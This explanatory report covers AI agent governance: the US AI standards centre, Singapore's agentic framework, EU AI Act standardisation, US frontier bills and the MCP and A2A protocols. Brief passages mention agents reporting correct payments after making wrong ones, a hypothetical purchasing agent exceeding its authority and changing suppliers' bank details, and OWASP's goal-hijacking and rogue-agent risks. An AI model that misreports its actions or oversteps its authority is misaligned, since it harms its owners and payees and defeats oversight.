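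### A centre with three names

The AI centre's history complicates the claim that agencies are independent. The Biden administration set it up within NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

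Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden behaviour in rival countries' AI, and to resist foreign rules that burden American technology. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. According to FedScoop, the centre's main role looked much the same. Both readings have some merit. The centre continued to evaluate models and deal with industry, but it was now also told to defend American companies abroad, which is an awkward duty for a neutral author of standards.

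The change to "super intelligence" in the autumn of 2026 mattered less. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to change how people talk about AI. NIST kept the centre's list of duties almost word for word.

Its leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The centre had also stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress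 began asking why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, reported critics' fears that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

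The defenders may be right about money, which the centre plainly needs, but the critics' worry concerns the main reason for preferring an agency. Since the September accord, a report that a signatory's agent was unsafe would embarrass President Trump as well as the company. The agency has gone on publishing methods, including both November drafts, but in late November the centre's web page still featured a June assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Outsiders can check published methods for bias, but they can't know whether an American agent failed unless they see the results.

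### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is written for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, so it deals more directly than NIST's work with the problems of a company with an invoice agent. Following it is voluntary, though organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. It groups its advice under four "dimensions".

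The first is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. An organisation considers, among other things, whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It then limits the agent's tools and access to what the task requires. The invoice agent would need to read the purchasing database but not edit it, because if it could create the order that justifies a payment, the check would be useless.

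The second dimension is to make people meaningfully accountable. The organisation decides in advance which actions need a person's approval, particularly those with high stakes or permanent effects. A first payment to a new bank account would be an obvious choice. The authority also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before, and advises organisations to check periodically whether human approvers still catch mistakes.

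The third dimension is technical controls and processes. Before deployment, testers should check whether the agent completes the whole task, follows the organisation's policies and uses its tools correctly. For the invoice agent, they should examine the instruction that reaches the bank as well as the agent's final message, since an agent can report a correct payment after making a wrong one. The framework also recommends a gradual release, so the company might start with a few regular suppliers and monitor the results before adding others.

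The fourth dimension concerns the agent's users, who should know what the agent may do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Staff who work with agents should also have training. The authority also worries that employees will lose basic skills as agents take over routine work. If nobody in the accounts department has matched an invoice by hand for two years, the department will struggle to catch the agent's errors when it approves invoices.

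The authority called the framework a living document and asked companies to send in examples of their own deployments. It issued a revision with case studies in May, four months after the first version. Case studies can show other companies how to turn a general recommendation into a working control. They are weaker evidence that the control prevents harm, because companies are more likely to volunteer deployments that went well.

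Cyber-security agencies from several allied countries also published joint guidance in 2026, "Careful adoption of agentic AI". They treat agents mainly as a security problem. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and giving an agent only the access its work requires, which overlaps heavily with Singapore's first dimension. The agencies focus on what an attacker could do with an agent's permissions, while Singapore gives more attention to the people around the agent, including the manager who answers for it and the clerk who has stopped paying attention. A company that uses an agent to process invoices has reason to read both, since it could lose money through either a forged invoice or an inattentive approver.

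### What a buyer can rely on

Suppose a vendor tells a buyer that its invoice agent "follows Singapore's framework". No assessor has confirmed this, and no public register lists the companies that follow the framework. If the vendor limited which tools the agent can use but never tested the agent, the claim might be partly true. A plainly false claim could count as deceptive advertising in many countries, but a partly true one is harder to challenge.

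Voluntary guidance also tends to influence the companies that need it least. A vendor that already worries about payment errors will read it and improve, while a careless one can save the expense and charge less. Unless buyers can tell the two apart, the careful vendor is at a disadvantage. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) makes the related complaint that the October practices on incidents leave victims dangerously exposed.

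A buyer can make the useful parts of the guidance binding by writing them into the purchase agreement as plain requirements, for example that the agent must never change a supplier's bank details and must keep a record of every payment instruction. The vendor then faces a penalty for breaking them. The buyer still has to find out whether the vendor has broken them, and a small firm buying a standard product may have to accept the vendor's terms.

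The agencies' defenders also make the broader argument that guidance often gains force later. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part in NIST's work on agents early, before the resulting standards influence purchasing requirements and supervision. Bank supervisors have already acted on their own. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, gave its examiners a framework in November 2026 for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in payments.

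### The precedent of the Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the usual example of voluntary guidance that later became mandatory for some organizations. President Obama ordered it in February 2013, and NIST published the first version a year later, after public workshops. It grouped security activities into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Adoption was voluntary, and NIST did not certify organizations that used it.

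The federal government was the first to make the framework compulsory, when President Trump ordered the heads of federal agencies in May 2017 to use it to manage their cyber risks. The following year Ohio passed a law that gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they can show that their written security programme reasonably conforms to the NIST framework or another text on the state's list. The law does not require any company to follow the framework, but it gives companies a financial reason to do so and gives judges a document to compare a company's conduct with.

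NIST's AI guidance has begun to follow the same path. A Texas law in force since January 2026 can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. The older framework is also used in work on agents. NIST, NSA and CISA built their October practices on its second version and refer to its individual controls throughout.

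There is good evidence, then, that regulators and legislators adopt such texts. The evidence about courts is thinner, because in Ohio and Texas lawmakers told judges to consider NIST's work, which is different from judges adopting it unprompted. Adoption also did not remove the original weakness. In 2016 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for poor data security, told businesses that they could not really "comply" with the framework, because it was neither a standard nor a checklist. Ohio's law leaves a court to decide after a breach whether a company's programme conformed, so the buyer of an invoice agent would get that judgment only after losing the money.

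A legal defence also protects the company that followed the guidance rather than the person harmed. If a state gave agent vendors a similar defence, a supplier whose payment went to a thief might lose a claim that would otherwise have succeeded. This could still be fair if the guidance prevented enough thefts, but most existing guidance for agents is so general that a vendor could qualify for the defence without doing much to prevent them.

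The best evidence that buyers can make guidance binding comes from another NIST publication, SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information held by contractors. The US Defense Department wrote it into contracts and told suppliers to meet its requirements by the end of 2017, but relied largely on suppliers to report their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently following the requirements. The department then developed a certification programme, which it began adding to contracts in November 2025 and which requires outside assessment for some of the more sensitive work. The guidance therefore had both assessors and a penalty about ten years after NIST first published it. The Defense Department is the largest buyer of weapons in the world, and a company buying software to pay its invoices cannot make the same demands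 of its suppliers.

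## Binding law and formal standards bodies

The Defense Department could make its suppliers follow a standard because they wanted its contracts, but a legislature can impose one on every company that sells in its territory. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for the makers of high-risk AI systems and leaves much of the technical detail to formal standards bodies. Those bodies are late with the standards, and the EU has postponed the duties partly to wait for them. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on advanced AI, but Congress had passed none of them.

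### The case for public rules

If an employer uses an agent to read job applications and choose whom to interview, an engineer can measure how often the agent rejects a suitable candidate and estimate what it would cost to halve that rate. But whether the remaining errors are acceptable depends on how much the candidates' interests count against the employer's. The candidates did not choose the agent and have no contract with its vendor. A purchase agreement mainly protects the buyer, and the candidates have no seat in an industry body, but they can vote for the people who make the law.

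Law also binds companies that would rather stay out. Meta could decline to join the Standards Authority, and a careless vendor can ignore Singapore's framework and undercut its rivals, but a statute applies to both. If the authorities enforce it, careful vendors no longer lose business to careless ones.

In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen took ARI's call for mandatory, government-set standards to Senate leaders. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Break-ins by AI agents that summer support this complaint, but they are weaker evidence that a government would have written a rule that prevented them.

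A parliament is poorly placed to write and update the tests, so under the European approach legislators vote on the aim and a standards committee turns it into requirements. The committee works by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points from any significant group. This requires more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. Rival vendors, their customers and consumer groups can all object to a test that favours one company.

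### From the AI Act to the Official Journal

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that tracks corporate lobbying, cites an estimate that these make up 10 to 15% of all AI. The duties would normally apply to the recruitment agent but not to the invoice agent, however much money it moved, because paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list.

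The process starts with the Act's essential requirements. Among other things, the maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records of its operation, let people oversee it and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure for accuracy, so the recruitment agent's vendor knows that it must limit errors but not how many are allowed. The EU has written product laws in this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained to the EU's ombudsman in February 2026.

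The Commission then asks the standards bodies to supply the details. It sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in June 2025 with a version that matched the final text. The request covers ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in 2021. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, appoint the experts who write the drafts. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not draft the standards and cannot vote.

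Once a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on it.

The finished standard goes back to the Commission, which checks it against criteria agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, a second tester should be able to reproduce the tests, and the requirements should concern the product, not the competence of the company that makes it. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation.

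Citation gives the standard legal effect. Authorities presume that a vendor who follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A vendor may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, but the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* observes that most firms would find the incentive to follow it impractical to ignore. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

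Of the six marks of maturity, this system does best on consequences for failure. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The system does worse on independent assessors, because vendors assess most high-risk systems themselves. The recruitment agent could therefore reach the market without any outsider having tested it.

### One finished standard and two new deadlines

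CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work, so the experts could not simply adapt an existing text.

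In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned of damage to consensus. Their warning matters because consensus is much of the reason for giving this work to a standards body instead of a ministry.

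The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management. The public enquiry on the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, opened on 30 October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and by the end of July CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced publication. These last stages, after the drafting was finished, took more than eight months.

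Its legal status is harder to establish. CEN's catalogue listed the standard as "Not Harmonized" after the vote, but Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, lists it as in force as a harmonised standard from 14 October, and the Parliament's briefing also gives October. A vendor who wants the presumption of conformity should check that the standard is cited in the Official Journal, because publication by CEN-CENELEC does not confer that presumption.

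EN 18286 is also only a management-system standard, which covers a provider's governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. It does not measure how well the recruitment agent chooses candidates. In October the other standards the Commission had requested, including those on accuracy and human oversight, were still in development.

The missing standards were one reason the EU changed the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, as Euronews (2025) reported. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the recruitment agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

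Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the postponement was partly meant to give companies the standards before their duties begin. That seems fair to the companies, which would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement only gives Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and a later date doesn't change them. People who think the requirements are right object to the delay itself, since a candidate whom an agent rejects in 2026 gets none of the high-risk protections.

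The Commission's request covers ten subjects, and agents are not among them. JTC 21 also works on standards outside the request. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, it has published 18 standards and has 35 in development. The published ones cover subjects as different as environmental sustainability and the competence of AI ethicists. An agent in a high-risk use will have to meet the general requirements, but these can miss what is specific to agents. For example, a record-keeping rule might require the vendor of a recruitment agent to log every rejected application but not the instructions the agent received from another agent.

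Most agents run on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, which the AI Act regulates separately. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but according to the Parliament's briefing, only a harmonised standard can provide the presumption of conformity.

### What ISO, IEC and China offer

ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) covers any organisation, of any size, that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. Both the invoice agent's vendor and the company that bought the agent could therefore obtain a certificate, but that certificate would have the same limits as one for ISO/IEC 27001.

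The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, which would have saved JTC 21 some work. It concluded that the standard could not, because the two texts have different aims and use "risk" in different senses. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. An employer might meet all its hiring objectives with an agent that unfairly excludes older applicants. CEN has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but that does not reverse the Commission's conclusion.

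SC 42's 2022 terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. This definition fits a robot vacuum cleaner about as well as it fits the invoice agent, so it does not settle the disagreements over terms that trouble buyers.

Any international standard with firm requirements for agents would have to go through ISO and IEC's voting stages. National bodies first vote on whether to start the project. Experts write a working draft, and the committee comments on it until its members broadly agree. All the national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on the draft, with one vote per country. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. If the vote leads to technical changes, the national bodies vote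 again on a final draft. The procedure makes it hard for one country to dictate the result, but it takes long enough that the standard may fall behind the technology.

China can take a shorter route because its government can make a national standard itself binding. Chinese standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and those with "GB/T" are recommended. The national cybersecurity committee, TC260, prepared a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025. It has also published an advisory AI safety governance framework. The labelling standard was not designed around agents and is of limited use to the invoice agent's buyer, because a label can show a supplier that a machine wrote an email but not that the machine had authority to pay.

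On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reports. Such oversight would still need agreed tests to be useful to an assessor, and those tests would have to come from bodies like SC 42 or from cooperation between national testing agencies.

### Who sits on the European committee

The case for the public route assumes that elected people decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Act weakens that assumption because it requires the risk remaining after a provider's safety measures to be "acceptable" but does not define the term. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that legislators have passed a question about fundamental rights to a private committee. Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. Experts can agree on a flame test more easily than on how much bias to allow in a recruitment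 agent.

The committee may also avoid the question. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told the Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a company could tick every box and the harm might remain. If both are right, the recruitment agent's vendor will learn from the standard how to look for bias but not how much to remove.

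It therefore matters who the experts are. By searching LinkedIn and other public sources, the Observatory found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands together, voiced similar opinions, and turned out to have the same manager.

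The Commission responds by citing a survey that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Neither the survey nor the Observatory's count is very reliable. The Observatory could find only people who advertise their role, and consultants have more reason to do that than civil servants. The survey covered only the experts who answered it, and an "independent" may have corporate clients. Two months before the survey began, the Commission had acknowledged to the Observatory that industry still supplied the majority of participants.

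A register of participants and their employers would settle the matter, but the rules of CEN and CENELEC prevent one. Under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal the names or employers of other attendees. The Commission says that even its own officials can see only which national body appointed an expert. It rejects applying the strict conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards work, because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems and know most about them. This is a reasonable argument against banning experts with conflicts of interest, but a poor reason to withhold their employers' names.

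Industry's numbers also matter more at the start of the process than at the end, when national bodies cast the formal vote and the Commission can refuse to cite the result. Whoever supplies the first draft has an advantage that a later vote may not remove. Shrishak explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as the starting point. AI companies' own safety frameworks could enter European standards in the same way.

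Civil society groups also take part, but with fewer people. The EU pays an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These grants cover every industry, from toys to lifts. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. A small-business organisation leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

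Outsiders also have trouble getting access to the standards. CEN and CENELEC's national members sell them, and working drafts are confidential. A rejected candidate might have to pay to find out what the law presumes to be good enough. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to release some harmonised standards to two non-profit organisations because it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that the ruling covers cited standards but does not think it covers drafts or minutes, which it says it must withhold to protect CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

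The Observatory took its complaint to Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. The case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026) shows that she closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she still wanted more openness. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub has filled part of the gap on their own initiative by building a free online map of the drafts and their progress, which people outside the committee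 previously had to piece together themselves.

### Three bills before Congress

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

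By 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much the government would do itself:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
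|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who sets the rules | The new regulator sets up evaluations | The new regulator sets up evaluations | The government also sets safety standards |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
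| What binds companies | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | The government's safety standards |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |

The FRONTIER Act would burden companies the least. But if the government can block a model without a binding standard, a developer may not know in advance what it has to achieve. The MONITOR Act makes the decision explicit by requiring a licence. Both acts would depend on the quality of the outside verifiers, so somebody would have to accredit them.

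Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. This matters because several of the summer's incidents happened during testing. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight in their development. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

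The SAFE draft was also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help all three, but President Trump could still veto them.

Like Hassabis's plan, all three concentrate on the most advanced models and are not aimed at the invoice agent. That may be sensible if the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, but it means that neither the EU's high-risk rules nor the American bills would set a standard for ordinary commercial payments.

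The companies also draft laws. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it even harder for the government to stop a dangerous release. Legislators were free to ignore the draft, but a company that can supply finished legal text has some of the same advantage in Congress that it has in JTC 21.

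### Licensing without a statute

The American government can already stop a release without any of these bills. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

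*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the law and national security publication Lawfare, argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of what the administration already does. The argument is persuasive with respect to the government's power, because a developer that has watched the government pull a rival's models is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional.

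The arrangement is much less like a licence when judged as a source of standards. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the conditions and can usually appeal against a refusal. The administration has kept its framework private, so a developer cannot tell whether its model would pass, and outsiders cannot tell whether two companies received the same treatment. The government can impose the strongest consequence available, withdrawal from the market, but has published no requirements or tests. A statute could supply these, which gives even people who dislike licensing a reason to support the MONITOR Act.

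Whichever law applies, officials need the skills to use it. The Commission says its AI Office has enough expertise to judge the European standards, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. But comparing a draft with the law is easier than testing a frontier model, which government evaluators would have to do under the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Department's AI centre is already short of money and senior staff. Even if Congress passed the strictest of the three bills, the regulator could still depend on the companies' engineers to explain the test results.

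## Open protocols written by engineers

Engineers have been writing standards for agents without waiting for Congress or the European Union. A protocol is a set of rules for how programs exchange messages, and an agent needs one to reach a company's mail, database or bank. By late 2026 many leading AI products used the same one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a foundation funded largely by technology companies managed it. Supporters of this approach want the people who build and connect agents to put safety rules into the software. The approach works best for rules about which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission.

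### The case for working code

Engineers who write a protocol usually release software that follows it. Other developers then soon find out which parts are ambiguous or don't work, whereas a committee can argue for months about whether a requirement is practical. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, has long summed up its method as "rough consensus and running code".

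Adoption can also be quick. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and about a year later It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* listed Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted it. MCP's maintainers published four revisions between March 2025 and July 2026. CEN and CENELEC took more than three years to publish one standard after the Commission's first request. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the European committee, because a message format raises few of the disputes over values that slow the committee's work.

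A safeguard in a protocol reaches every product that follows the protocol, while Singapore's advice to limit an agent's access reaches only the deployers who choose to follow it. Since June 2025, MCP has required clients, the programs that connect an agent to its tools, to tie each credential to a single server. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, this requirement and a related one replaced most of the protective code that companies had written on their own.

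Software can enforce some protocol rules without an inspector. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to use a one-time secret during sign-in, which stops a thief from using an intercepted sign-in code. If the sign-in service does not advertise support for this safeguard, the client must refuse to continue. A service that omits it therefore loses connections immediately, a faster penalty than any fine under the AI Act. But this works only when the other side can see the omission. A server that never checks whether a credential was issued for it will still connect normally, and its owner may not discover the mistake until somebody exploits it.

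### How an agent reaches a tool or another agent

Without tools, a model can only list steps for its user to carry out. MCP gives it a standard way to take those steps itself. The company puts a program called an MCP server in front of each tool, such as the purchasing database, and the agent's harness contains the client. The client requests a list of tools, with each tool's description and required inputs. When the model picks one, the client sends the server the tool's name and the inputs, such as an order number. The server runs the query and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. The same server works with any AI product that supports MCP.

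The July 2026 revision made each request self-contained, which makes it easier for a company to spread the work over several machines. It also set up a formal system of optional extensions, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains. Extensions keep the core protocol small, but a safeguard published as an extension works only in products that support it.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a structured file that lists what the agent can do and how to contact it. Another agent reads the card, settles on a format and sends a task. The receiving agent can report progress, request more information and return a result. Before A2A, developers wrote custom code for every pair of agents built on different frameworks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).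 More than 150 organisations now back A2A, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services.

The invoice agent could use MCP to query the purchasing database and A2A to have a specialist agent check the supplier's bank details. But the specialist's owner wrote the agent card that describes it, so the card is about as reliable as an advertisement. A digital signature would prove who wrote the card, but not that the agent checks bank details well.

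### Eight companies with full votes

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block a framework for building agents. A2A joined in August 2026. By late October the foundation hosted ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026).

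Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, argued at the launch that only open governance could give such projects transparency and stability, as quoted in SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation*. Influence over the new foundation nevertheless depends heavily on money, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page makes clear:

| Level | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Influence |
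|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limited to eight, all taken) | $350,000 | Guaranteed board seat and full voting rights |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 | Takes part in working groups; may nominate people for committees |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and governments) | None | No vote or board seat |

InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) lists the eight Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also has one seat on the technical committee that reviews proposals for new projects. Nalley, who works for Amazon and chairs the board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that anyone may watch the committee's meetings. The article also describes seven working groups, open to all members,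 on subjects including identity, reliability and purchases by agents.

JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Wells Fargo joined the Agentic AI Foundation in 2026 as Gold members. They would see many of the failed payments, but they share their board seat with every other Gold member. In October, the foundation announced that it had 305 members, including NIST as a new Associate (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). NIST is the agency most likely to write US guidance on agents' identity, but as an Associate it has no vote.

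These rules matter less than they would in the planned Standards Authority, because a company can use MCP without joining anything, and can copy and change the code if it dislikes the maintainers' decisions. Copying is a weak remedy in practice, though, because a small vendor would struggle to sell a version that no longer works with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Work at the IETF, W3C, OWASP and FIDO

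The Model Context Protocol (MCP) takes its rules on permission from OAuth, an IETF standard that lets people give one application limited access to their account in another without sharing a password. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1, which was still an IETF draft when MCP's July revision came out. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has drafted WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser, but the draft is not yet a W3C standard.

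OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The first risk is goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent through text it reads. The others are tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, compromised components from suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Protocols can do a lot about identity and messages between agents, but much less about goal hijacking, because a hijacked agent still holds valid credentials.

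The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords), deals with how people authorise purchases. In March, the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, published a paper on the wider subject, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

### One payment, from permission to record

In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on agent identity (knowing which agent is acting) and authorisation (deciding what it may do), alongside the agency's wider initiative on agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) calls for systems to tell agents apart from people, link an agent to the user it serves, and tie each action to the agent that took it. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

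Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others replied to NIST's request for information on agent security. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), many wanted each agent to have unique credentials and limited authority, and wanted operators to be able to revoke its access at machine speed. NIST staff followed with the design tenets for identity systems that Booth introduced in October. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, and the centre has not yet published its planned practical guide.

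The invoice agent shows why so many companies replied. An owner in a hurry might give it the login of an existing purchasing account. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent set up this way. The agent raises orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details, and investigators have only fragments of chat and tool logs to work from. No named person was responsible for the agent, and its credentials lasted far too long.

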